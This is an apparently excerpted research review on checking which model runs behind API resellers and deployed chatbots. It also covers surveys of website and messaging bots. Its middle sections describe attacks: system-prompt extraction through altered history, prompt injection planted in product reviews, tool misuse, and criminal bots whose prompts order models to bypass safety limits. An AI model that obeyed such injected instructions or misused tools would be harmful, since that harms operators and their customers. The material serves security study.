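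The number of requests needed to detect a substitute that handles a smaller share of traffic depends on how distinctive its replies are. Halving the share roughly doubles that number if the substitute often gives replies that the genuine model almost never gives, and quadruples it if the two models' replies overlap heavily. In simulations with eight pairs of models and two rounds of questions, KBF reached 95% power once a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, or once a substitute of the same class handled 22% to 55%.

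Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, show that a test can miss a substitute model even when the tester receives answers from it. They simulated a service that replaced a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company. Among 125 answers, a tester is practically certain to receive some from Luna, but their accuracy test flagged the service in only 4% of simulations. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the same share, the test flagged the service every time.

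### What testers have found among resellers

The tests were mainly a response to resellers, which offer other companies' models through their own APIs, often below the official price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which both KBF and IRIS cite, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. It also examined eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), LLMmap matched the replies to a different model from the one on sale. The model that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

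On test services whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases where the service ran the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Errors at those rates could not explain 11 mismatches. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These four may be errors, because fingerprinting often confuses related models and a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make such a substitution.

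A correct match did not guarantee the same performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own API.

According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) also recorded silent model downgrades and switches in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Fang and colleagues used KBF to flag 7 of 28 reseller endpoints, six of them selling Claude models.

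The newest measurements, from November 2026, cover 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. This difference is only suggestive, because the p-value was 0.07 and the sample was not random. They retested 35 reseller-model pairs after 11 to 18 days, and seven had gained or lost a flag.

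None of these flags establishes fraud. One reseller that charged the official price gave replies that mentioned disabled tools, a sign that it had wrapped the model in instructions for a coding program. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Either a long hidden system prompt or altered token accounting would explain the difference.

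A dishonest provider might also train its substitute model to pass these tests. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found that extra training can help a weaker model pass as a stronger one. The training worked best against trained classifiers. Against model equality testing, the trained substitutes passed 23% to 60% of checks when they imitated a larger model of the same family, compared with 7% to 43% without the training. The researchers did not try the rank-based test, KBF or IRIS, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters.

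### From an API to a chat window

An operator can run verification tests more easily than its customers can. A pharmacy that buys its model through a reseller, for example, may sincerely but wrongly tell customers that its assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If it has API access, it can send the reseller questions without its system prompt, query the reference model with the same settings, and repeat the test regularly. It may not be able to do this through a bot-building service that hides the API behind a dashboard.

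Many operators never name their model, so a tester in a chat window often has no claim to check. If a pharmacy does name the model behind its chatbot, the tester still doesn't know the system prompt, temperature or retrieved documents. A test that compares the chatbot with the bare model therefore has a false null hypothesis. The replies differ because the chatbot has instructions to act as a pharmacy assistant, and a powerful test will detect that difference even if the pharmacy named the right model.

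*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a test that asks five multiple-choice questions fifty times each. The test clearly separated most of 240 pairs of models. But it rejected DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits when the model was told to answer directly, in lowercase or in a fixed data format, even though the model itself had not changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, but failed every time under most of the larger ones.

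KBF looks the most promising for a messaging bot because it still worked when models were given a customer-support role, and it needs neither token probabilities nor a local copy of the model. Its sets ranged from 105 to 681 questions, and a message can carry up to ten, so one audit might take 11 to 69 messages. That is feasible in a chat, although the tester may be unable to clear the thread. The larger obstacle is that the pharmacy's assistant may not answer questions about obscure facts, although the models in the customer-support trial did. KBF excludes unanswered questions, so the tester gets no result if the bot declines them all.

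## Attempts to identify the model behind live services

Researchers have named the model behind roughly two hundred live services run by others, nearly all of them sold or shared as aids to crime. Sellers of such services often advertise their own model with no safety limits, which gives security companies a reason to check which model the service actually uses. Few people would investigate an ordinary service, such as a pharmacy's assistant, in the same way. Researchers mostly used simpler methods than those in the laboratory. They asked the bot, got it to reveal its instructions, read the seller's code or looked at the bot's page on the platform that hosted it.

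### Two chatbots sold through Telegram

In June 2025, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks reported in *Cato CTRL Threat Research* on two Telegram chatbots called WormGPT (Simonovich, 2025). Sellers had advertised both on BreachForums, a forum for cybercriminals. The original WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and closed in August 2023, but later sellers kept the name. Simonovich concluded that the bot sold by keanu ran on xAI's Grok and the one sold by xzin0vich ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI.

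Simonovich got keanu's bot to disclose what it ran on, and it named Grok. Grok is not one of the names that models most often give by mistake, so the answer is some evidence of the underlying model. The answer also went against the character the seller had written for the bot. A few days later, Simonovich got the bot to disclose its system prompt, which by his account set out that character and told the model to bypass Grok's safety limits.

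After a few more days, the bot disclosed a different system prompt that included new instructions not to reveal it. The seller had changed the bot while Simonovich was studying it, and someone who can rewrite a bot's instructions can usually switch its model too. The statement and the two prompts, which date from different days, make it likely that the bot ran on Grok during that period, but they don't establish what it ran on a month later.

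The best evidence that xzin0vich's bot uses Mixtral is a line in its disclosed instructions telling it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model. Whoever wrote that line probably also chose the model, and the line would have little purpose if the model were not Mixtral. Simonovich considered whether the line was left over from an earlier version or planted to mislead, but discounted both possibilities because the bot also recited two details of Mixtral's design.

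Those details are weak evidence. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. The bot gave two as the number of experts per token and eight as the number of key-value heads, which are parts of the mechanism that relates a token to earlier ones. Both figures are correct for Mixtral, but Mistral AI had published them. A model cannot count its own components. It can only repeat such figures from its training text or its context, or guess them, so any later model that learned about Mixtral from the web could give the same answer. The same two numbers also appear in xAI's published description of Grok-1, a version of Grok that it released openly in 2024.

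Simonovich expressed "high confidence" in the Mixtral attribution, and that confidence must rest mostly on the one line of instructions. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* called both attributions likely, which fits the evidence better.

xAI and Mistral AI did not confirm the identifications or answer requests for comment, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Simonovich told the outlet that xAI could in theory recognise the sellers' system prompts in requests to its API. Mistral AI may have no record of requests to Mixtral, because anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere.

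### Malla: source code, hosting pages and a classifier

The largest set of attributions, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024). *Malla* studied malicious applications built on language models in 2023, and named them "Mallas". It found 14 commercial services on underground markets and 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two platforms where users can build chatbots on other companies' models.

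The models behind the projects were easy to identify because each project's hosting page named its model. The pages listed GPT-3.5 for 174 projects, Claude-instant for 14, GPT-4 for six, and Pygmalion-13B and Claude-2-100k for two each. The platform supplies the model, so its label is much better evidence than anything the chatbot writes.

Lin and colleagues obtained samples of only nine of the 14 commercial services, partly because some sellers took payment and sent nothing. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which contained references to two older OpenAI models, Davinci-003 and Davinci-002. The researchers used web traffic and a hosting page to identify the model behind BadGPT and XXXGPT as GPT-3.5. They considered the clues for three others inconclusive, so they trained a classifier to choose among six candidate models.

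| Service | Clue | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | Its chat interface named Davinci-003 | Davinci-003 |
| EscapeGPT | Its web traffic included a setting that named GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5 |
| FreedomGPT | It named a model called Liberty, whose download link led to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored |

The other three candidates were Davinci-002, GPT-J and Pygmalion-13B. To train the classifier, the researchers sent each of the six models 20 requests for malicious code, taken from the sellers' advertisements. They sent every request six times at each of 21 temperature settings. Six of the 15,120 queries failed, leaving 15,114 replies. As with LLMmap, the classifier was a neural network trained to tell the models apart by their replies.

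The classifier's precision and recall were both 0.87. Precision is the share of replies attributed to a model that came from it, and recall is the share of a model's replies that the classifier attributed to it. Lin and colleagues measured both by cross-validation, training the classifier on four-fifths of the replies and testing it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. If they divided the replies at random, the test replies answered the same 20 requests as the training replies, often at nearly the same temperature. Identifying the model behind a live service with its own hidden instructions is harder.

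The agreement with the clues is still some evidence that the classifier identified the models correctly. A classifier that picked at random among six models would match all three clues once in 216 tries. Suppose that DarkGPT's claim to run Davinci-003 had an even chance of being true before the test, and that the classifier is right 87% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other five models. If those five are the only alternatives, a matching answer raises the probability of the claim to 97%. If the only alternative is an unlisted model, for which the classifier picks at random, the probability rises to only 84%. A service could plausibly have used an unlisted model, since 22 of the free projects ran on GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude models, none of which was a candidate.

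DarkGPT is also the only one of the three services whose listed address was a Telegram bot. Lin and colleagues attribute the disappearance of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT to OpenAI's withdrawal of Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. If a bot stopped working on the day its supposed model was withdrawn, that would be further evidence of which model it used, independent of its replies. But the study records only that DarkGPT was unavailable by March 2024, and two services that used other models had also disappeared by then.

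Kaya and colleagues asked live website chatbots a published question about the model's training cutoff date, but many replied with dates from their operators' documents or instructions. The researchers dropped the question, tried no other fingerprinting methods, and ran their own experiments on the commercial models that the plugins most widely supported.

### Newer cases

In one newer case, the model's provider confirmed the attribution. Xanthorox is a paid chatbot that its developer first announced on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and sells as a web application. The developer claims it uses custom-built models on dedicated servers and no outside API. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo repeatedly asked it what it ran on, and it named Google's Gemini Pro. Its disclosed system prompt instructed the model to disregard moral limits. The researchers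 found the instruction odd if the developer controlled the model, since many models without such limits are free to download.

Sancho and colleagues sent their findings to Google, which replied that Xanthorox had been "accessing our models" in violation of its policy on prohibited uses. Google can check its own records, so its reply is far stronger evidence than the bot's statement. The reply confirms that Xanthorox used Google's models but does not identify the version. Sancho and colleagues had inferred Gemini Pro 1.0 because the bot said it could handle 72,000 tokens at once, but Google gave the Gemini 1.0 models a limit of about 32,000. The bot may have invented the 72,000 figure.

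Google's reply also does not establish whether Gemini handled every request. Sancho and colleagues thought it equally likely that Xanthorox used several models as they became available. In a report on the misuse of AI, Google says the service relies on jailbroken commercial APIs, which give access to models whose safety limits someone has bypassed. Tom's Hardware also quotes Google referring to "commercial models" in the plural.

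The seller of a website called Kriminal.ai denied that it was a jailbreak around another company's API. But *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, reports that the code the site sends to visitors' browsers contains a list of suppliers, with links to the billing pages where the operator tops up its credit. The list gives xAI as the main supplier for all chats and names three Grok 3 models. When asked to drop its character, the bot answered that it was Grok 4. The code and the bot's answer both point to xAI but differ on the version. The code may have been out of date, or the bot may have been wrong. ThreatDown calls such self-reports "suggestive, not evidence".

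The same code offers Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but doesn't show how the operator obtained access to it. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) therefore treats the use of Grok as confirmed by two methods and the use of Claude as supported only by the code. Neither company has said publicly whether it acted against the accounts behind the service, according to SiliconANGLE.

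In two other cases from 2026, researchers did not need to question a bot. In May, Trend Micro found the exposed files of someone who ran a Telegram channel to defraud politically engaged Americans. The operator used Gemini to write the channel's posts and Venice.ai to power a chatbot that imitated a financial terminal. This identifies the chatbot's supplier but not necessarily its model, since Venice.ai offers more than one.

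In the other case, the security company Positive Technologies and the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University in Russia found an open Mistral model in leaked source code from a "hacker AI" sold on the darknet, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The system prompt instructed the model to pose as an AI without restrictions. Operators of open models may therefore write such instructions too, which makes a jailbreak in the system prompt weaker evidence of a rented commercial model.

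Few of the many bots on messaging platforms have been traced to a specific model. Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots*, collected 32,071 Telegram bots and sent each one two standard commands. The replies can show what a bot is for, but they reveal little about which model it runs on. There appear to be no published cases on WhatsApp or Discord comparable to the two Telegram bots in Simonovich's report.

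### How strong each kind of evidence is

The strongest evidence of which model a service uses comes from someone who can see its requests reach the model. The chatbot's own replies are easier to collect but much easier to misinterpret. The table is ordered from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Evidence | Where researchers had it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from the model provider or hosting platform | Xanthorox; the 198 Malla projects | It may cover only some of the traffic, or name only the company |
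| The operator's source code or files | Evil-GPT; WolfGPT; the darknet service | The live version may differ from the copy |
| Supplier names in web code or traffic | Kriminal.ai; EscapeGPT | Labels may be out of date, or the server may ignore them |
| Disclosed instructions that name a model | xzin0vich's bot | The line may be a leftover or a decoy, or the bot may have made it up |
| A fingerprint or classifier | DarkGPT; EscapeGPT; FreedomGPT | The right model may not be on the list |
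| The bot's own statement | keanu's bot; Xanthorox; Kriminal.ai | Models misname themselves, and operators can supply a name |
| Recited technical details | xzin0vich's bot; Xanthorox | The details may be public, shared with other models or invented |

It is debatable whether disclosed instructions or fingerprints are better evidence of which model a bot uses. Lin and colleagues found that disclosed instructions can be close to the real ones. Their extraction method succeeded in 93% of cases when tested on 143 projects whose instructions were public, and the recovered text scored an average of 0.83 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Bots on other platforms, or with newer models, may disclose less or invent more. Even genuine instructions help only if they mention the model, which the pharmacy's might never do. A fingerprint doesn't depend on such a mention, and it could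 be the better evidence if the list of candidates is long and there is a good check for unlisted models.

Several weak clues about a model's identity are stronger evidence together if their errors are independent. For Kriminal.ai, the supplier list and the bot's answer would both have to be wrong in the same direction for the identification to be wrong. Repeating a question to one bot adds much less evidence. Xanthorox gave the same system prompt on repeated attempts, and sometimes without being asked, so the text is probably genuine, but it could still name the wrong model.

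Someone testing the pharmacy's WhatsApp assistant without permission would normally have only the last four kinds of evidence, because the bot sends no web code to the customer's phone and the pharmacy's files are private. Google answered questions about Xanthorox because the service had broken Google's rules. It would have little reason to tell a stranger which model a lawful customer rents.

### Why laboratory accuracy remains untested on live bots

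To measure a method's accuracy on live services, a tester must name the model behind each of many services and then learn whether each answer was right. None of these cases meets those requirements. Simonovich never learned whether either attribution was right. The researchers who had source code or operators' files could read the model's name there, so they had no reason to fingerprint it. Xanthorox comes closest, because Google later confirmed the researchers' inference, but it is a single case, and one correct answer could easily come from a method that names the right company only half the time. It also tested self-report rather than LLMmap or a similar fingerprinting method.

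Lin and colleagues report the classifier's answers only for the three services whose models they did not know for certain, although they could have tested it on known models. They knew the models behind four commercial services, and all of those models were among the classifier's six candidates. They also knew the models behind all 198 projects, 176 of which used a candidate model. They could have used the projects to measure how often the classifier named the right model, and to see what it did with the 22 projects whose model was not a candidate. They had already collected 26,730 replies from the projects for another part of the study.

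Published cases would overstate how often testers identify the right model, even if someone later confirmed them all, because a security company is unlikely to publish a report saying that it couldn't identify a bot's model. A fair trial needs operators who know their model and agree to reveal it after the testers have committed to an answer. The pharmacy could do this as part of a test it commissions, but a result from one bot would be very weak evidence of the testers' accuracy. Even if testers named the right model for 45 of 50 bots chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 78% to 97%.

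## Surveys of deployed chatbots

Researchers who survey live chatbots mostly study how operators have set the bots up, what the bots disclose and which data they can reach, rather than which model they run on. Kaya and colleagues published the most detailed such survey in November 2025. It covers bots on websites, and there appears to be no equivalent for WhatsApp or Telegram. Surveys of messaging platforms have mainly examined how much of users' conversations bots and service companies can read.

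### How the website survey found its bots

Kaya and colleagues first searched the WordPress marketplace for plugins and kept seven of the 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, did not use a language model for chat, or did not let owners customise them with the site's own data. They then added ten commercial plugins that work on any website. They left out enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the sample leans towards small organisations.

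Each plugin leaves a recognisable piece of code in a web page. The researchers searched for this code in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, which covered 38.3 million domains, and found it on 10,417 websites. In the April 2025 edition they found it on 17,474, an increase of 68%, or about 56% without the two plugins that have no August count. The sites were in 93 languages, and their owners included local governments, universities, charities and international airports.

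A marker shows only that someone installed a plugin. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 of the sites at random. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still contained the marker, 162 displayed a chatbot, and 125 had a chatbot that answered. Of the 93 visible chatbots that ran through a commercial intermediary, 86 answered, compared with 39 of the 69 that called the model provider directly with the site owner's own key. Failures in the latter group were often due to the owner's credit running out.

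Applying the 62.5% success rate to the August list gives about 6,500 working bots (5,800 to 7,200, allowing for sampling error). Counting every marker as a chatbot would overstate the number by about 60%.

### What 300 live bots disclosed

The most popular plugin was one of the eight that did not check the conversation history sent by the visitor's browser. Kaya and colleagues used this flaw to try to collect system prompts from 300 randomly chosen websites that ran the plugin. They also asked each bot directly for its instructions, which worked on 1% of the bots. Using the flaw raised the total to 73% (219 bots).

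The researchers exploited the flaw in two slightly different ways, which succeeded on 56% and 55% of the bots. At least one of the two worked on 73% of the bots, so roughly a third must have disclosed their prompt in one attempt and withheld it in the other. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a bot protects its instructions.

The researchers had no copies of the real system prompts to compare with the replies, so they read each reply for typical features of a system prompt: commands addressed to the model, a role for it to play, and rules for its behaviour. They counted a reply as a disclosure if at least three sentences had these features, whether it seemed to quote the prompt or paraphrase it.

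This rule can count an invented prompt as a real one. A model can make up three suitable sentences, because its training text probably includes many published system prompts. The rule would also exclude a real prompt of only two sentences.

Comparing the disclosed prompts with the plugin's own templates gives better evidence that they are genuine. The developer offers customers ready-made system prompts, and 76% of the disclosed prompts contained more than 80% of one of these templates, including about 31% that were exact copies. A model inventing its instructions is unlikely to reproduce a template almost word for word, so about 166 of the 219 disclosures are very probably genuine. For the other 53 or so, the only evidence is that the reply looked like a system prompt. Counting only the supported cases, the researchers obtained system prompts from about 55% of the 300 bots. Lin and colleagues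 could check their extraction method on projects whose instructions were public, and a similar check with a few willing website owners would have shown how often the three-sentence rule was right.

Nearly all the disclosed prompts (97%) included an instruction to refuse requests outside the bot's subject or its documents. Most of the owners' changes were small. Owners named the bot, added an address or a business description, set a tone, or told the bot to ask for the visitor's contact details. About 5% of prompts included an explicit instruction to collect personal details, which then also reach the bot-building service and the model provider.

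This helps an outside tester interpret a refusal. If the pharmacy used this plugin on its website and the bot declined to write a poem, the most likely reason would be an instruction in the system prompt, although a filter could produce the same reply. The tester could also guess much of the prompt's wording from the plugin's documentation. But the percentages describe only the 219 bots that disclosed something. Owners who wrote unusual or stricter instructions may be more common among the other 81, in which case fewer than 76% of all 300 prompts would be near-copies. The plugin's developer has also replaced the templates since the study.

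Copying on this scale seems to be less common among companies that build their own AI products. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed by volunteers, from 62 companies. Only a few pairs of companies shared much wording. The highest overlap was between two coding assistants, Cline and RooCode, an openly published offshoot of Cline. Shop owners probably copy more because they start from the template in a plugin's dashboard, while companies with their own engineers write their prompts from scratch. A tester who works out which bot-building service the pharmacy uses may therefore learn more about its prompt than one who knows only the model.

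Leaked prompts vary in how closely they match the real ones. Patsakis and colleagues compared five leaked prompts for Claude models with the text that Anthropic had published. Four contained 76% to 94% of the published text, measured in runs of five words, and the fifth contained only 38%. The leaked prompts were five to eight times as long as the published ones, mostly because they included instructions for tools. The published text may leave those instructions out, so the extra length does not show that the leaks are false.

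### Shop bots that draw on customer reviews

Many plugins can copy text from the operator's website for the bot to retrieve. Kaya and colleagues tried 17 of these plugins on test pages, and 15 also copied text that outsiders had written, such as product reviews. A review can contain a prompt injection. If the bot retrieves the review when another customer asks about the product, the model may follow the reviewer's instruction, even though that customer has done nothing unusual.

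To see whether live bots were exposed, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops with a working bot on the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments at 41 of the shops, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers posted no reviews of their own, but asked each of those 36 bots up to five questions, such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen bots answered with specific details from the reviews.

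With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval around 13% is about 8% to 21%. The real figure for these shops may be higher than 13%, because some bots refused to discuss customers and might have used the reviews if asked a different question. But every shop in the sample used a plugin that offers automatic copying, so the result does not describe online shops in general, although the paper's abstract is worded as if it does.

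Exposure is also not the same as an attack, and none of the 13 answers showed a bot following a reviewer's instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) shows that instructions aimed at AI systems are already common on public web pages. It found about 15,300 of them, 95% of which came from 54 recurring templates. It is unknown how many have reached a shop's chatbot.

An operator would have trouble discovering that text written by outsiders had influenced a chatbot's answer, because the dashboards of most affected plugins record the customer's message and the bot's reply but not the text the bot retrieved. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that identifies the parts of a page where outsiders can write, so that the site's owner can exclude them. It found the right parts on all ten shops they tested, with one false alarm, at a cost of about five cents a page.

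### A controlled replication on 11 models

A tester cannot change a live bot's system prompt while keeping everything else the same. Kaya and colleagues therefore built their own version of a plugin chatbot, which sold water bottles and used 35 real product pages. They ran it on five models from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. All 11 came out in 2024 or 2025, so the success rates may not hold for current models.

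The researchers played an attacker who tried to obtain the system prompt, get the sales bot to do a programming task, and make it misuse a tool by sending staff a notification with a link the attacker had chosen. They tried each attack under three system prompts. One was loose, one told the bot to do nothing outside its role, and the strictest also explicitly ruled out programming. They ran every combination ten times on each model, so each percentage below is based on 110 runs.

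| Attacker's aim | Route | Loose prompt | Stricter prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the system prompt | User's message | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Obtain the system prompt | Altered history | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Get a programming task done | User's message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Get a programming task done | Altered history | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Misuse a tool | User's message | 37% | 38% | 37% |
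| Misuse a tool | Altered history | 48% | 67% | 71% |

The altered-history rows cover changes to the bot's own earlier messages, and all 11 models accepted those changes. The paper's text gives a success rate of about 20% for programming through a user's message under the loose prompt, but its table shows 11 successes in 110 runs (10%). Ten of those successes came from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Stricter prompts reduced off-topic use. With ordinary user messages, the programming task never succeeded once the prompt told the bot to keep to its role. The same prompts did not reduce tool misuse, and misuse through an altered history became more frequent. A rule about staying on topic probably doesn't help because sending notifications is part of the bot's job, and the rules for when and where to send them are in separate tool instructions. When the researchers added rules against misuse to those instructions,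 attacks succeeded 40% to 75% less often. They did not test whether an attacker who knew about the new rules could get around them.

Tool misuse through user messages averaged 37%, but individual models misused the tool either in every run or almost never. The three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused it in every run, under all three prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 never did, and the five OpenAI models did so in two of 150 runs. Ten attempts on one model give much less information than trying ten models, so the averages depend heavily on which 11 models the researchers chose. For the pharmacy, the choice of model would matter far more than the average.

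The loose prompt may also be weaker than what live bots use. It is based on the plugin's most common template, which tells the bot to refuse questions outside its information, but the researchers describe their version as having no strict limits. A live bot with the unedited template might resist the programming task better than the first column suggests.

In April 2025, few live bots had tools that an attacker could misuse. The most popular plugin had added support for tools two months earlier, and Kaya and colleagues found them enabled on 144 of the roughly 7,600 sites using it, about 2%. The most common tools were web search (43 bots) and appointment booking (40). Another 42 bots had tools that the sites' developers had written themselves, such as order tracking. The researchers identified the tools from the code and traffic that the plugin sent to visitors' browsers, without triggering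 any.

A second experiment put the attacker's instruction in a product review and had an innocent customer ask about the product. The instruction was to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. The attack succeeded in roughly 30% to 40% of runs when the software added the review to the end of the system prompt, depending on the prompt and on whether markers set the retrieved text apart. The rate was between 6% and 13% when the software labelled the review as a tool's output, which models are trained to give less authority. Seven of the 17 plugins gave retrieved text the same authority as the system prompt. The operator usually cannot change this, because the bot-building service decides how to label the text.

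### What bots can read in group chats

Users of a website bot write only to the bot, but people in a group chat write mostly to each other, and a bot in the group may receive those messages too. *Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on five platforms.

| Platform | Messages a bot can read in a group | What it can learn about members |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | All | Who wrote each message, and the full member list |
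| Telegram | Commands and messages that mention it, or all messages if the developer turns privacy mode off | Who wrote each message it receives |
| Discord | Commands and messages that mention it, or all messages after a review by Discord | Who wrote each message, and the member list after the review |
| WhatsApp and Viber | All, through an ordinary account that software controls | Everything that a human member can see |

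WhatsApp and Viber had no official support for group bots when researchers compared them. People who wanted one used software to run an ordinary account, which generally breaks the platform's terms. Other group members may be unable to tell such an account from one run by a person.

Chou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bots can Snoop*, measured how much more a bot can receive than it needs. They examined a Discord bot that posted links to programming tutorials when a message began with a certain command. Its public source code showed that it had to receive every message to find the ones with the command. Of 246,685 messages sent to its group in 2019 and 2020, 580 (0.24%) were meant for the bot. The others included an email address pasted by accident. In January 2022 the bot switched to a newer type of command, and Discord now sends the bot only the messages that use it.

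To estimate how common the problem is, the same team analyzed a collection of Telegram messages from 2015 to 2019. Of the 1,577 bots in it, 718 (46%) had privacy mode turned off and could read everything in their groups. Some, such as moderation bots, would need that access to function. About a third of the 718 were in more than one group. Telegram gives a bot the same identifier for a person in every group, so the bot's operator can connect what that person writes in different groups. In 3.4% of the cases where a user and one of these bots shared a group, they also shared another. The data covered public channels and only the members who had posted, so the figure may be quite different for private groups.

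In October 2024, *Bot Among Us* surveyed 374 people who had seen or used bots in messaging apps, and only 41.7% correctly identified which messages a bot on their platform could read. People who rated their knowledge highly did no better on this question than the rest. Many assumed that a bot sees only the messages it needs, or that deleting a message also removes it from the bot's records.

Edu, Mulligan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security and Privacy Risks of Chatbots in Messaging Services*, surveyed the permissions requested by Discord chatbots. They collected 20,915 bots from the leading directory and could read the requested permissions of 15,525. About 55% asked for administrator rights, which include every other permission. Many of these bots also asked for other permissions, which is redundant and suggests that some developers do not understand the permission system.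 Only 676 bots (4.35%) linked to a privacy policy.

Permissions show only what a bot could do, so Edu and colleagues also tested what bots actually did. They created 500 private Discord groups, added one bot to each, and had fake users hold a short conversation. Each group also contained a web link, an email address and two documents that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. Only one bot set off the alerts, when someone opened the link and the Word document. A message then appeared under the bot's name asking what this was, worded as a person would write it. The developer had apparently logged in as the bot to look around.

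One case in 500 implies, at 95% confidence, a rate of at most about 1.1% for bots like those in the sample. But the trap could detect only operators who opened something, so it would have missed a bot that stored every message and opened nothing. The researchers also chose the directory's most popular bots, because the less popular ones were mostly offline or unused.

On Discord, a bot's developer has to check that users have the right to give the bot a command. Otherwise an ordinary member could use an administrator bot to remove other people. Edu and colleagues searched bots' source code for such checks and found them in 73% of 925 JavaScript bots, but in under 3% of 718 Python bots. They searched both groups for the same four pieces of code, all of which follow the style of Discord's JavaScript library. Python bots may therefore have performed the checks in ways that the search missed.

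Most of these Discord and Telegram bots date from before operators began connecting bots to language models. The permission rules are the same whatever software runs the bot, so a bot that uses a language model can have just as much unnecessary access. The consequences may be worse, because a language model can infer a person's location or habits from casual remarks that an older bot would have ignored.

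### Who opens a link sent in a chat

The company that carries the messages may also process them. Kirchner, Koch and colleagues, in *A Black-Box Privacy Analysis of Messaging Service Providers' Chat Message Processing* (2024), tested for this from outside on 105 services: 36 phone apps, 41 websites with a chat function, and customer chats on 28 company websites. In each chat, they sent links to web pages created for that chat alone. Nobody else knew the addresses, so any visit meant that a person or program had read the message. The visitor's IP address showed whether the request came from one of the researchers' own devices or from a server.

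Servers visited the pages after chats on 34% of the services. Many of these visits were harmless, since apps often fetch a page to show a preview of it. But a preview has to appear at once, so it would not explain the seven cases in which visits continued well after the chat had ended. The gaming platform Steam was still requesting one page 30 days later.

Four of the 28 company chats led to visits to the links the researchers had sent. The researchers had opened each chat with a note asking any human reader to ignore the links, but they could not rule out that an employee clicked one. Two of the four companies used the same chat supplier, Drift, and five internet addresses appeared in the visits from both, so Drift probably processed the messages itself as well as passing them on. If the pharmacy's bot runs through an intermediary, that intermediary may also process customers' questions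 about medicines. The other 24 chats produced no visits, but a company can store and analyse a message without opening the links in it.

Testers using this method on a messaging bot have to account for the platform opening links itself. In these tests, Telegram's servers fetched the links, so a visit to a link sent to a Telegram bot may come from Telegram rather than the bot. WhatsApp created its previews on the sender's phone, so a visit from an unfamiliar server would be stronger evidence that the operator or one of its suppliers had opened the link. However, Kirchner and colleagues tested WhatsApp only in chats between two people, and more companies handle the message when a customer writes to a business through the API.

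### What carries over from websites to messaging apps

Findings about website bots that concern the model and its instructions should carry over fairly well to messaging platforms. If a bot-building service offers the same template for websites and WhatsApp, its customers will probably copy it in both places. The pharmacy's WhatsApp bot can also draw on reviews from the pharmacy's website, because the software retrieves the text before it answers, whichever app the customer uses. Findings about tool misuse should carry over too, because WhatsApp customers can send the kind of ordinary messages that made four of the 11 models in the replication misuse a tool every time.

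Kaya and colleagues found chatbots by searching a web archive for traces of each plugin, but this method does not carry over to WhatsApp bots, which may have no web page. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of Telegram and Discord bots from public directories, though these miss unlisted bots. None of these surveys has an equivalent list for WhatsApp. Researchers have tested individual WhatsApp bots, as in *SIM-UT* (2026), where simulated users held conversations with three deployed health assistants, including one that coaches women with diabetes in Kenya. Three bots are too few to estimate how common a fault is.

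A website also sends the visitor's browser a lot of information that a messaging app never shows. Four of the 17 plugins sent the owner's system prompt to the browser in readable form, and the most popular one revealed which tools were switched on. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that nine of 42 chatbot websites passed users' exact words to outside tracking companies, and that 21 passed on conversation titles. Those trackers run inside a web page, so an operator cannot add them to a WhatsApp chat, although links in the bot's replies may lead to pages that contain them.

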